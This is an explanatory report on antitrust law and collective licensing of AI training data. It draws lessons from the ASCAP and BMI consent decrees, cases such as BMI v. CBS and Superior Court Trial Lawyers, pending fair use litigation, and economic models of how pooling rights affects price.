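# Collective licensing of AI training data: antitrust lessons from the ASCAP and BMI consent decrees

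## Who owns training data and why owners want to bargain together

In collective licensing, many copyright owners license their works through one organization, which collects the fees and divides them among its members. The largest American examples are two music societies, ASCAP (the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers) and BMI (Broadcast Music, Inc.). Since 1941, both have operated under court orders that limit how they may use their members' combined power over price. Owners of text, music, images and other data would now like to license their work for AI training in a similar way. Competitors who agree on a price ordinarily break antitrust law, so these owners can look to the music societies' experience under the court orders for guidance.

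Training data is the material from which an AI model learns. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns statistical patterns from documents, and an image generator does much the same with pictures. The developer, meaning the company that trains the model, has to copy the material to process it. The law professors Lemley and Noti-Victor estimated in the University of Chicago's *ProMarket* in 2025 that a language model is trained on billions or even tens of billions of works, and one common type of image generator on roughly two billion images.

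### Who controls the data and how developers get it

Copyright initially belongs to whoever creates a work, but creators often transfer it. Songwriters commonly assign theirs to a music publisher, and recording artists assign theirs to a record company. A newspaper, however, owns the copyright in its staff journalists' articles from the start. People who post on a site such as Reddit usually keep the copyright in their posts, but the terms of service give the site broad rights over them, and the site controls the servers. Reddit can therefore license the whole collection to Google without owning the copyright in most of it. This section calls all of these parties rightsholders because they own a copyright or otherwise control access to data.

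Copyright protects expression, not facts, so it generally doesn't cover a person's clicks, location history or medical readings. European data protection law gives people rights over such information, but *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) notes that the law provides no mechanism for collective action or sale.

Developers have gathered much of their text by scraping, which means using programs to download web pages in bulk, or from public collections of scraped pages such as Common Crawl. A website can ask scrapers to stay away through a file called robots.txt, but the request has little legal force of its own. The digital publisher Ziff Davis claimed that OpenAI had unlawfully circumvented an access control by ignoring the file. The court dismissed the claim because such directives "are merely requests", according to Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party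 in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. Barriers that actually block access seem to carry more legal weight. Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, reports that a judge let Reddit's suit against the AI search company Perplexity proceed, finding it plausible that Perplexity had conspired to get round access controls through third-party scrapers.

Developers also pay for data. They commission experts to write new material, hire annotators to label data they already have, and buy some material by the book or by the minute of video. Most big corporate deals are licences between one developer and one publisher or platform, giving the developer access to an archive or live feed for a fixed period, usually without exclusivity. Developers get more data from their own users, who give up rights over it in exchange for a free or subsidized service.

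Very little of the money reaches the people who made the data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that only 7 of 24 major deals paid the original creators. The other 17 paid only an intermediary, such as News Corp, Reddit or the academic publisher Wiley, and not its journalists, users or researchers. Among the exceptions, HarperCollins splits its fee evenly with authors, and journalists at *Le Monde* receive a quarter of the revenue, which they won through their union. The count is based on public announcements, company filings and press reports, so it probably misses smaller deals, and the general pattern is more reliable than the exact proportion.

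Large owners do so much better partly because developers set minimum sizes below which a negotiation is not worth their time. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas add two problems peculiar to data. A buyer cannot judge a dataset's quality without examining it, and a buyer who can examine it can also copy it. The buyer also cannot tell by inspection whether the seller has the rights. Both problems favour a well-known intermediary that can vouch for a large collection.

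In news publishing, too, deals tend to go to large companies, though size alone does not decide who signs and who sues. Tobitt lists deals between News Corp and Meta, between Google and both CNN and the British publisher Reach, and between OpenAI and India's two largest newspaper groups. Tobitt also lists more than 30 American local publishers, with 400 titles among them, as plaintiffs against OpenAI and Microsoft. The *New York Times*, however, is suing OpenAI and Microsoft while it licenses its journalism to Amazon, and USA Today Co has also gone to court.

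A novelist who refuses a developer's terms removes one book from billions of documents, and the resulting model would be much the same. If every trade publisher refused at once, the developer would have a problem. This difference in leverage is the main reason for owners to bargain together. Another is that negotiating work by work would be too expensive for both sides. In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, the law professor Sag (2026) doubts that pooling rights would solve this second problem. Sag argues that licensing can handle millions of rights, as ASCAP shows, but "simply won't scale into the billions", and that a market will form only around concentrated, high-value sources such as Reddit. If Sag is right, collectives might still cover books or recorded music but leave out most of the web.

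### Whether training needs a licence

No American statute directly addresses whether developers need permission to train AI on copyrighted works. Copyright owners have the exclusive right to copy their works, and nobody disputes that developers make copies, so the cases depend on fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use (especially whether it is "transformative", meaning that it gives the work a new purpose), the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the work.

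In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for AI developers that groups of authors had sued for training on their books. Both judges, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, found the training highly transformative, though neither ruling binds other courts. The *Bartz* ruling did not excuse the pirated copies that Anthropic had kept in a permanent library, and Anthropic later settled those claims. In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm. He suggested that better-prepared plaintiffs could win on a theory of "market dilution", in which AI-written works might flood the market and crowd out human ones even if no single output copied any particular book. Sag stresses that this passage was a side remark and did not decide the case.

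The first appellate decision reached the opposite result, on somewhat different facts. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judicial opinion. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered plain-language questions with passages from opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train the search engine. Each memo paired a legal question with several passages, and the contractor drew on thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions. The trial judge found that 2,243 headnotes had clearly been used in the memos. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed that this was not fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that ROSS "aspired to be a direct competitor" and had used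 the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

The decision's reach is uncertain. It binds federal trial courts in only three states and the Virgin Islands, and the court noted that ROSS's system was not generative because it returned existing text instead of composing new text. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) lists other differences from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, including that headnotes are relatively uncreative and that ROSS competed more directly with the owner. Direct competition hurt ROSS more than it should hurt the maker of a general chatbot. But the difference in creativity could count against the chatbot maker, because copying uncreative material is usually easier to excuse than copying novels, and ROSS lost anyway. Copyright lawyers expected other courts to test the reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's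 *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

The largest test is pending in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is overseeing a dozen or more combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. The plaintiffs include the *New York Times*, other news publishers and a class of book authors that Stein has not yet certified. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that the parties asked the judge in September 2026 to decide fair use without a trial. OpenAI and Microsoft contend that their models learn from works rather than reproduce them, while the publishers call the training unlicensed copying that yields competing products. Outsiders filed 56 briefs, of which Kang counts 29 for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and 8 for neither. Stein had not ruled as of late November 2026.

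The Justice Department also sided with the developers, in a statement of 1 September that Stein is free to disregard. The department called training fair use and warned that only the largest technology companies could afford licence fees. Albanese (2026), in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*, notes that the department took "no position" on whether a licensing regime would be feasible, and that it disagrees with the head of the Copyright Office about fair use.

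In October 2026, a California judge heard music publishers' claims that Anthropic had trained its Claude models on song lyrics. She appeared open to the fair use defence at one hearing (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*), but at another nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer': Fair Use Fight Irks Anthropic Judge*).

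What rightsholders can ask for depends heavily on how the courts decide these cases. If the courts settle on fair use, a developer may train on anything it can lawfully reach, and a rightsholder can sell only what copying does not supply: material behind a login, a live feed, clean files, or permission to show passages in a chatbot's answers. That permission could be worth a good deal. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told Stein that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. Platforms and large publishers would keep signing deals for these things. An author whose books are already in circulation would have almost nothing to sell, and neither would a collective of such authors.

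If training does infringe, a copyright owner who refuses to license a work can threaten to sue. Statutory damages range from $750 to $150,000 per work, according to Lemley and Noti-Victor. Rijo reports that publishers in the OpenAI litigation assert 10.8 million works, so even the minimum would come to about $8.1 billion if every work qualified for a separate award. A developer facing that risk would pay for legal safety, and would much rather buy it from one seller than from thousands.

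Licensing deals can also affect how courts rule on fair use. Lemley and Noti-Victor explain that courts increasingly let plaintiffs count lost licence fees as market harm if a market for such licences exists or is developing. Each deal that a developer signs can then become evidence against its own defence. Lemley and Noti-Victor consider this reasoning circular, because a use would stop being fair once somebody agreed to pay for it. (Lemley represents Anthropic and Stability AI in some of the cases.) Both California judges took a similar view in 2025 and refused to count lost training fees as harm. The appeals court in New York has set conflicting precedents. It found Google's scanning of books fair even though a proposed settlement had laid out a licensing scheme. But in a 1994 case against the oil company Texaco, it held that photocopying journal articles was not fair use, partly because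 a collective, the Copyright Clearance Center, already sold licences for it. A working collective licence for AI training might therefore strengthen the argument that developers need a licence.

### How antitrust law treats joint bargaining

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The plainest example is price fixing, in which competitors agree on a price instead of each setting its own. Two newspapers that want to sell their archives to a developer compete in that sale. If they agree that neither will accept less than a certain fee, they have fixed a price, and owning the copyrights does not excuse them.

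Courts judge plain price fixing under the per se rule, which means they condemn the agreement without studying its effects. A reasonable price is no defence. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits and asking whether the parties could have achieved those benefits in a less restrictive way. Defendants seldom survive the per se rule and often win under the rule of reason, so the choice between them can settle a case. A group of rightsholders that does more than agree on a price, for instance by creating a licence that no member could offer alone, can argue for the rule of reason.

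Monopoly is a seller's power to raise prices above the competitive level, and monopsony is a buyer's power to push them below it. American law forbids certain ways of getting or keeping either power, but not the power itself. A collective rights body, which licenses the works of many rightsholders and divides the fees, could become a monopolist if it held every important catalogue in its field. Developers might already have monopsony power. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas mapped 78 training data deals and describe the market as relatively concentrated. This is far from proof, because concentration is only one sign of market power and most deals are private. The reported concentration does explain why rightsholders tend to talk about powerful buyers when they ask to negotiate jointly, while their critics talk about cartels.

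### ASCAP, BMI and their consent decrees

Songwriters faced a version of this problem more than a century ago. Their legal position was better than that of data owners today, because Congress had given them the right to control public performances of their works in 1897, but they had no practical way to collect payment. In a decision quoted in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Issues Related to Performing Rights Organizations* (2025), a court later wrote that theatres, dance halls and bars were so numerous, and performances so fleeting, that no single owner could negotiate with the users or catch those who did not pay. The users, in turn, could not track down the owner of every song they wanted to play.

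ASCAP, founded in 1914, was the first lasting American performing rights organization, or PRO. A PRO licenses the public performance of songs on behalf of songwriters and music publishers. ASCAP's customers range from broadcasters and streaming services to restaurants and roller rinks. Most take a blanket licence, which lets them play anything in the catalogue as often as they like for one fee, usually a flat sum or a percentage of their revenue. The licence covers the composition but not the recording, which has a separate copyright.

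Broadcasters, who were ASCAP's customers, founded BMI in 1939. ASCAP had tried to double its rates, and the new PRO offered lower fees and easier membership terms, according to the Orrin G. Hatch Foundation's *Music Licensing in the 21st Century* (2019). The foundation put the two societies' combined share of American performance rights at roughly 90 percent. Smaller PROs, such as SESAC and Global Music Rights, compete with them for members and are not parties to the decrees.

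At about the time BMI appeared, the Justice Department sued ASCAP on the theory that the blanket licence was price fixing. The case ended in a consent decree, a settlement that a court adopts as its order and can enforce. The main dates are these:

- **1941.** ASCAP settled, and BMI, whose business raised the same concern, accepted a decree of its own that year. Members became free to license their songs to users directly, and the societies had to treat similar users alike.
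- **1950.** After several lawsuits against ASCAP in the late 1940s, an amended decree entitled users to a licence on request and empowered a federal court, known as the rate court, to set a reasonable fee when the two sides could not agree.
- **1994.** BMI's decree gained a rate court, 44 years after ASCAP's.
- **2001.** The court approved the last amendment to ASCAP's decree.

Both consent decrees remain in force. ASCAP and BMI still license many competitors' songs at one price, under conditions that few other sellers have to accept.

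Owners of training data who look to this example need to know whether they can lawfully set a price together, a question that a White House proposal of March 2026 also addressed. If they can, a common price might either reduce the dominance of the largest developers or do the most harm to the smaller companies trying to compete with them.

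## When licensing together counts as price fixing

Most of the law on when a new joint licence can justify a common price comes from lawsuits that cinemas and broadcasters brought against ASCAP and BMI between the 1940s and the 1980s. If sellers agree on a price without offering a new product, the agreement remains illegal, even if they are weak and the buyer is rich.

### The charges of 1941 and the cinema case

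The Justice Department's 1941 complaints against ASCAP and BMI were about more than price. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's later account, the department charged that the blanket licence, the only kind the societies then offered, illegally restrained trade, and that pooling their members' copyrights let the societies charge arbitrary prices. The radio company iHeartMedia (2019), which buys licences from both societies and wants the decrees kept, lists other practices that the department described. ASCAP took exclusive rights from its members, so stations could not license songs directly from songwriters. It charged for programmes that contained no music. It would not provide a complete list of its songs, so stations could not tell whether they were using them. It also excluded many composers and charged similar stations different rates depending on who owned them.

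Both societies settled, so no court ruled on these charges. Most charges concern a user's inability to buy music any other way, which became the main issue in the later cases.

Cinema owners complained that they had to buy a licence from ASCAP to show films whose music somebody else had already chosen. Using a song in a film requires two rights. The producer buys the right to record the song on the soundtrack, called the synchronization right, and whoever shows the film needs the right to perform the song in public. ASCAP barred its members from selling producers the performance right along with the synchronization right, so cinema owners had to get it from ASCAP. They could not switch to a cheaper song and had no practical way to deal with the songwriters. Any freedom the 1941 settlement had given members to license directly did not help the cinemas.

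In *Alden-Rochelle, Inc. v. American Soc. of Composers, Authors and Publishers*, 164 plaintiffs who ran 200 cinemas challenged ASCAP's blanket licences for films. Judge Leibell (1948) found that ASCAP had violated the Sherman Act and prohibited the practice, and a federal court in Minnesota did the same that year. The two rulings helped persuade the Justice Department to have ASCAP's decree amended in 1950. After ASCAP stopped selling blanket licences for films, a competitive market in those rights developed quickly, which suggests that the blanket licence had not been necessary there.

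### Why the Supreme Court did not condemn the blanket licence

The television network CBS sued ASCAP and BMI in 1969. It had held blanket licences since the late 1940s but wanted to pay only for the music it used. A trial judge ruled against CBS, and an appeals court then held that the blanket licence was illegal per se. In *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. CBS* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to one.

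CBS argued that songwriters and publishers compete with one another, that they had formed organizations that each set one price for all their songs, and that agreements among competitors on price are illegal per se. Justice White, writing for the majority, accepted that ASCAP set the price of its licence. But he reasoned that two partners in a firm also set a common price for their services, and no court condemns them for it automatically. The per se rule is for agreements that nearly always restrict competition and reduce output, so a court has to decide whether an agreement is of that kind before applying the rule.

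White thought that the blanket licence probably was not price fixing. He noted that songwriters had founded ASCAP because selling songs one at a time cost too much. Most users also wanted quick access to any song, with protection against infringement suits. ASCAP combined selling with monitoring and enforcement, which few songwriters could have afforded alone. An organization that sells a single licence to everything must set some price for it.

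White then treated the blanket licence as, to some extent, a different product from the songs in it. The licence gives immediate permission to perform any of three million songs, which no individual songwriter can sell. On this view ASCAP is a separate seller offering its own product, and the individual songs are its raw material. The agreement on price is then closer to a joint venture pricing what it makes than to rival shops agreeing on what each will charge.

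The argument depended on some facts about ASCAP and BMI. CBS did not claim that members had agreed on prices for their individual songs. Members could still sell directly, and the trial judge had found that nothing prevented CBS from buying that way. White also gave weight to the consent decrees. Government lawyers and judges had examined the blanket licence for decades without banning it, which made it harder to say that the licence had no redeeming value. The Court held only that the rule of reason applied, not that the licence was lawful, and White warned that it might not survive that test.

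A new collective for training data would begin without a decree. White gave government supervision as one of his reasons in the 1979 decision, so a developer suing the collective would certainly point out that it has none. iHeartMedia goes further and argues that the decision "rested explicitly" on supervision, which would leave the collective very vulnerable to an antitrust suit. That seems too strong, since the different-product argument does not depend on supervision, and White said that a decree alone might not save a naked price-fixing scheme.

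White observed in his footnotes that songwriters license some rights individually, including those for stage musicals and recordings, because users can negotiate for them well in advance. He added that new technology might undercut the case for blanket licensing. AI developers plan their training runs ahead of time and need instant permission less than a disc jockey does, so the argument from speed is weaker for AI training than it was for music. But the argument that there are too many works to license individually is much stronger, because a large training set contains billions of works, while the trial judge had estimated that CBS would need between 4,000 and 8,000 individual licences a year.

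Justice Stevens, the lone dissenter, agreed that the per se rule did not apply, but he would have held that ASCAP and BMI violated the rule of reason by refusing to license anything smaller than the whole catalogue. In 1971, for example, ASCAP refused a request from the network NBC for a licence covering only 2,217 particular songs. The per-programme licence that the decree required ASCAP to offer also covered every song. Under a licence for the whole catalogue, a current hit in prime time costs a network no more than an unknown tune in a soap opera, so the network has no reason to economize and a new songwriter cannot win business by charging less. Stevens also objected that the fee was a percentage of the user's advertising revenue, which reflects the customer's ability to pay rather than the value of the music.

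The same objection applies to a blanket licence for training data. A developer that pays one fee for everything has no reason to prefer a cheap source to an expensive one, although other factors, covered in the next section, also affect overall prices.

### When a buyer has a real alternative

The case went back to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. In *Columbia Broadcasting System, Inc. v. American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers*, Judge Newman (1980) decided it without the weighing of harms and benefits that the rule of reason normally involves. He held that the blanket licence did not restrain trade if CBS had a realistic opportunity to buy from individual owners instead. If it did, the lack of price competition between songs came from CBS's own preference for the blanket licence.

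CBS had never tried to buy a performance right directly. The trial judge had found that owners would readily sell to such a large customer, and an agency already brokered thousands of sales of synchronization rights. If direct licensing failed, the decree entitled CBS to return to the blanket licence immediately. CBS also feared that owners of music already recorded in its stock of films would demand extortionate fees. Newman replied that the evidence did not support this fear and that CBS had accepted the risk when it acquired the films without the rights. A developer that has already trained a model on unlicensed works and now complains about the owners' bargaining power might well get the same answer.

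Newman also rejected CBS's preferred remedy, which was for ASCAP to charge a set amount for each use of a song. He wrote that it would be "classic price-fixing" for an organization of competing songwriters to set those amounts if users could feasibly buy from the owners. Such a schedule might be defensible only if direct licensing was not feasible. Separate prices are thus harder to defend than a single fee, even though they look more like a market, because ASCAP's members could each have sold permission for one song but only the collective could sell permission for all of them. By the same reasoning, a collective of data owners would find one fee for a whole archive easier to defend than a set price for each article or photograph.

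CBS was an unusually powerful buyer, so its case left open whether smaller buyers also had a real alternative. The Second Circuit's *Buffalo Broadcasting Company, Inc. v. American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers* (1984) concerned the owners of about 750 local television stations. A trial judge had ruled for the stations and barred ASCAP and BMI from licensing the music in syndicated programmes, the films and series that independent producers sold to the stations. In another opinion by Newman, the appeals court reversed because the stations had not proved that they lacked a practical alternative.

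One alternative was the per-programme licence, which covered the whole catalogue for a single programme. It cost 9 percent of that programme's revenue, while the blanket licence cost between 1 and 2 percent of nearly all the station's revenue. The stations called the per-programme price prohibitive. The court answered that the two percentages applied to different sums, that the stations had not shown the price was unreasonable for what they received, and that the rate court could lower it.

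The stations could also have dealt with the songwriters, but they presented no evidence that any station had ever offered a composer money for a performance right. A music publisher testified that he would not line up at the door of a station in Idaho Falls, but would devise a system for licensing stations if he had to sell his music that way. The Second Circuit took this to mean that sellers respond to total demand, so even small buyers could expect a broker to appear once enough of them were willing to pay.

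These rulings make it hard for a buyer to win a lawsuit. A buyer that has never tried to purchase directly has no evidence that it couldn't, and the court gave no weight to the requests that stations sent to programme producers after filing suit. Stevens had worried in 1979 that smaller buyers would be shut out of a competitive market even if CBS could break into one. Under the 1984 decision, those buyers have to prove that they are shut out.

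But the societies won partly because of what the decrees already required. The per-programme licence, the rate court and the right to a licence on request all made it safer for a buyer to try an alternative. SESAC had no decree. According to iHeartMedia, broadcasters sued it for offering only a blanket licence, a court refused to rule for SESAC before trial, and SESAC settled on terms much like those of the decrees. A collective for training data would be wise to offer similar terms from the start.

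### Agreements with no joint product

A joint licence is defensible because the members create something new and remain free to sell their works separately. Rightsholders can also cooperate without creating anything new. A trade body might recommend a price while each member keeps selling its own work. A recommendation isn't an agreement, so the legal question is whether the members have agreed to follow it. Members might instead agree not to negotiate individually, which removes the direct licences that ASCAP's defence relied on. Or they might agree to boycott a buyer, withholding their works until it pays more.

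The leading case on boycotts for higher pay involved private lawyers in Washington, D.C., who volunteered for paid work defending poor people accused of crimes. The government's counsel told the U.S. Supreme Court that the city paid $30 an hour for time in court and $20 for other work. At a meeting of their association, a group of these lawyers agreed to take no more cases until the city raised the rates. The boycott severely disrupted the criminal courts, and the city gave in.

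The Federal Trade Commission ruled that the boycott was illegal per se. An appeals court set the order aside because the boycott also carried a political message, and it asked the commission to show that the lawyers had significant market power. The U.S. Supreme Court restored the per se rule in *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), in an opinion by Justice Stevens, who had dissented in 1979. The lawyers had agreed to restrict supply in order to raise their price, and they had created no joint product that needed a price. The boycott was illegal even though the old fees might have been too low, the cause was worthy, and the lawyers wanted to influence public officials. The commission did not have to prove market power.

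This is a severe precedent for rightsholders. They usually argue for joint bargaining on the ground that developers are rich and creators are underpaid, and the lawyers could have said much the same about the city and themselves. Under the decision, competitors may still campaign together for a new law, as the Department of Justice acknowledged in its brief, but the right to campaign does not protect an agreement to fix prices or restrict output in the meantime.

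A recent lawsuit over music in social media posts, not AI training, might have clarified where joint enforcement of copyright ends and a joint refusal to deal begins. In January 2026 X Corp., which owns the social media platform X, sued the National Music Publishers' Association (NMPA) and 18 publishers with their affiliates (X Corp., 2026). A platform avoids liability for its users' infringing posts if it removes them after a copyright owner sends a notice and bans repeat offenders. X alleged that in 2021 the NMPA had threatened to send such notices on an unprecedented scale, while offering to discuss a licensing "partnership" with the whole industry. Over the next year or so, the NMPA listed more than 200,000 posts in its notices.

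The three largest publishers stayed out at first, and one of them, Warner Chappell, proposed a licence of its own. According to X, all three joined the campaign by early 2023, after X had failed to sign, and no publisher had moved forward with individual licensing talks since then. X cited an earlier example, alleging that in 2019 several publishers broke off separate negotiations with the fitness company Peloton at nearly the same time.

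The publishers asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that X had not identified any negotiation they had refused, let alone an agreement to refuse, according to MLex's *Music publishers move to dismiss X Corp.'s US antitrust case* (2026). The 1979 Supreme Court opinion gives them some support, since White wrote that owners would hardly break antitrust law if ASCAP only policed the market and sued infringers. The facts about Warner Chappell support both sides. The large publisher sought a separate deal, but X also quoted emails in which the publisher said it was staying out of the notices in the hope of getting one.

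Bloomberg Government's *X's Antitrust Suit Targets Common Music-Industry Copyright Moves* (2026) reported that scholars disagreed about the suit. Kristelia García, a music law professor, said that takedown notices had long been a negotiating tool and asked what else the publishers could do about infringing posts. John Newman, an antitrust professor, thought that X had a good chance of defeating the motion to dismiss, because using an otherwise legal tool does not excuse competitors who combine their power to extract better terms. The publishers also could not easily use ASCAP's defence, since the NMPA is an advocacy group and does not exist to sell blanket licences.

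On 16 July 2026, before any judge had resolved the argument, the parties asked the court to dismiss the case permanently, along with an infringement suit that publishers had brought against X in Tennessee. Brittain (2026), in *Musk's X, Major Labels End Dispute Over Music on Social-Media Platform*, reports that the companies did not respond when asked whether they had settled.

### Four arrangements for training data

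Suppose a million small websites form a pool that sells developers one licence to all their pages and leaves every site free to make its own deals. The best argument for the pool is the one that succeeded in 1979. No developer will negotiate a million contracts, so the pool would create a market where none exists. It could also supply things that no single site can, such as a uniform format and protection against a million possible lawsuits. For this reason, the law firm Steptoe suggests that developers could look to ASCAP and BMI as a model, but it warns that pools need safeguards against price fixing and abuse of market power.

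The best argument against the pool is that if nobody can realistically buy from a million sites one by one, the sites' freedom to license directly means little, and the pool cannot rely on the reasoning of 1980 and 1984. The pool could still be legal, because a court would go on to weigh its harms and benefits, and the impracticality of separate deals would count in its favour. In a 1967 case, the parties agreed that radio stations could hardly negotiate with every copyright holder, and an appeals court upheld ASCAP's licence, although it too relied heavily on the decree.

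Much would depend on the pool's size. Noti-Victor and Tang (2024), in *Antitrust Regulation of Copyright Markets*, note that a single copyright gives its owner little market power because other works can usually substitute for it, but that owners who amass enough copyrights can charge high prices or keep newcomers out. A million small sites are a small part of the web, and a developer could probably do without them, so the pool would most likely survive an antitrust challenge. White reasoned partly that owners need some workable way to exercise the rights that copyright gives them, and the pool would lose that argument if courts decide that training is fair use.

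Five large publishers that share one negotiator have a weaker defense. Each can afford its own lawyers, and large publishers already sign deals with developers on their own. A developer that wants all five archives needs only five contracts. If the negotiator quotes one price for the group, or tells the developer that nobody will sign unless everybody does, the publishers have stopped competing with each other and produced little in return. A court could well apply the per se rule. The developer's size would not help the publishers, since Stevens wrote in 1979 that large buyers have the same protection as small ones.

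The publishers' best reply is that they can share an agent without sharing a price. Even the injunction that CBS sought against blanket licensing would have let ASCAP negotiate for an individual member over that member's own works. An agent could therefore carry five separate offers if each publisher set its own terms and didn't learn the others'. This would save on legal fees but wouldn't increase the publishers' bargaining power, which is presumably what they wanted from a shared negotiator. They could also build a real joint product, such as a searchable archive of all five newspapers with continuous updates, and sell it at one price while each still licensed its own articles separately. A court would ask whether developers valued the combination or the publishers had invented it to justify the shared price.

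A trade body can have a good reason to publish a price list. Most training deals are private, so a small publisher has little idea what its archive is worth and may accept far too little from a developer that has signed dozens of contracts. A list gives the publisher a starting point, and it can still charge more or less. The objection is that competitors can use a list to reach the same price without signing an agreement. If members discuss the list at meetings, promise not to go below it or punish those who do, they are fixing prices. Newman's remark about "classic price-fixing" concerned fees that ASCAP itself would charge, so it does not settle whether a trade body may publish prices that are only advisory. An independent firm's report of the range of prices in past deals carries little risk, but a committee of publishers that announces what a thousand articles ought to cost next year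 runs a serious risk of being treated as price fixing.

The members of a trade body might also agree to block developers' crawlers, the programs that scrape web pages, until the developers pay. Their best argument is that they are only defending their property. The lawyers in Washington withdrew a service that the city was paying for, whereas developers often take web pages without paying. Each site may lawfully block crawlers on its own, and White's remark about joint policing suggests that owners may cooperate to keep infringers out. They could reasonably share blocking software or a list of the crawlers that ignore sites' instructions.

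This argument probably fails because of the words "until paid". The members would be agreeing to withhold their data from a buyer to get a higher price, as the lawyers did with their labour, and they would have no joint licence to cite in their defence. If courts find that training is fair use, the claim to be stopping infringement becomes even weaker. A court would probably condemn the agreement without asking how much of the web the members controlled. Each site could still decide on its own to block crawlers, and the members could together ask Congress for an exemption letting them bargain as a group.

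## How pooling changes the price of data

When data owners pool their collections and sell one licence at one price, the price tends to fall if the collections are complements and rise if they are substitutes. Two collections are complements if a buyer needs both, and substitutes if a buyer can use either. For example, a developer that needs permission to train a music generator on a recording needs it from both the owner of the song and the owner of the recording, so those two rights are complements. Two archives of similar holiday photographs are substitutes.

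### The price with and without a pool

*Collective Rights Organizations* (Gilbert, 2017) traces the result for complements to the economist Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 used the example of copper and zinc, the ingredients of brass. To apply the result to data, suppose that licensing costs the owners nothing and that demand is Q = 12 − P, where Q is the number of licences sold and P is the total price of everything a developer needs.

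Owners A and B hold complementary collections and set their prices, a and b, separately. A earns a × (12 − a − b), which is highest when a = (12 − b)/2. Likewise, B earns the most when b = (12 − a)/2. Both conditions hold only when each owner charges 4. The developer then pays 8 for both collections, and each owner sells 4 licences and earns 16.

A pool would set the price P at 6, which maximizes its revenue, P × (12 − P). It would sell 6 licences and earn 36, or 18 for each owner. Developers would pay less and both owners would earn more than without the pool.

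The separate owners do worse because each ignores how its price affects the other's revenue. If A alone cut its price from 4 to 3, sales would rise to 5. A's revenue would fall from 16 to 15, while B's would rise from 16 to 20. A has no reason to make that cut unless it gets a share of B's gain, as it would in a pool.

More owners make the problem worse. With n owners, each charges 12/(n + 1), so nine separate owners would charge 1.2 each, or 10.8 in total, and sell very little. A pool of all nine could still charge 6.

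If A and B are perfect substitutes, developers buy from whichever is cheaper. When A charges 6, B can take every sale by charging 5.9, and A can reply with 5.8. The price falls towards zero. A pool would stop the undercutting and charge 6, which would roughly halve sales.

| Arrangement | Total price | Licences sold | Owners' combined revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two complements, separate owners | 8 | 4 | 32 |
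| Nine complements, separate owners | 10.8 | 1.2 | about 13 |
| Two substitutes, separate owners | near 0 | near 12 | near 0 |
| Any of these, pooled | 6 | 6 | 36 |

The gain from pooling complements depends on high prices driving some buyers away. Gilbert considers a single buyer known to value two essential patents at 100 together. Separate owners would charge that buyer 100 in total, and a pool could do the same. Developers negotiate the largest data deals one at a time, so pooling might lower prices in those deals by less than Cournot's model implies.

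### The cost of making deals

A pool also saves transaction costs, the time and money spent finding owners and negotiating and enforcing terms. Suppose a small website's pages are worth $20 to a developer, but a contract costs $200 in staff time. The two sides won't make a deal. A pool of a million such sites could sell permissions worth about $20 million under one contract, and would be worth forming if enrolling each site and processing its payment cost less than $20.

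According to the U.S. Copyright Office, one work's share of a model's value may be smaller than even a small negotiating cost. RAND's *Compensating Creators of Intellectual Property* uses the same comparison between value and negotiating cost to explain why copyright collectives exist. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre that opposes restricting what developers may train on, instead cites the Copyright Office's point as a reason not to build a market in training licences at all.

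Lowering transaction costs does not necessarily require a common price. According to *Is Collective Administration of Copyrights Justified by the Economic Literature?*, defenders of performing rights organizations usually assume that the savings exist, and less restrictive arrangements could often achieve them. Manne, Morris and Stout (2019), in *Comments of the International Center for Law and Economics*, add that computers have made it much cheaper to deal in individual songs, and find it plausible that users could look up each song's own price in an online catalogue.

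A catalogue of websites could work similarly. Each site would set its own price, and a developer's software would buy from thousands of them on standard terms. Substitutes would still compete, and most of the saving would remain. The catalogue would work less well for complements, because each owner would again ignore how its price affects the others.

### When separate licences protect the buyer

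Most collections fall between perfect complements and perfect substitutes. In Gilbert's example, applied to data, two collections together are worth 100 to a developer and either one alone is worth 80, so the second adds 20. If each owner charges less than 20, the developer buys both. If both charge more, it buys only one, and the owners compete for the sale. Separate owners therefore charge 20 each, or 40 in total, and a pool that charged 90 would more than double the price. Gilbert places the songs of ASCAP and BMI in this middle range because a radio station wants many songs but can usually do without any particular one.

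Lerner and Tirole (2004), in *Efficient Patent Pools*, developed a general theory of how pools affect prices. Their model concerns patents, but they expect it to apply to other forms of joint selling. The effect depends on what stops an owner who sells separately from raising its price. If the owner fears that buyers will give up the whole package, a pool always lowers the total price. If the owner fears that buyers will drop its patent and keep the others, a pool may raise or lower the total price. The more easily buyers can do without one patent, the more likely the pool is to raise the price.

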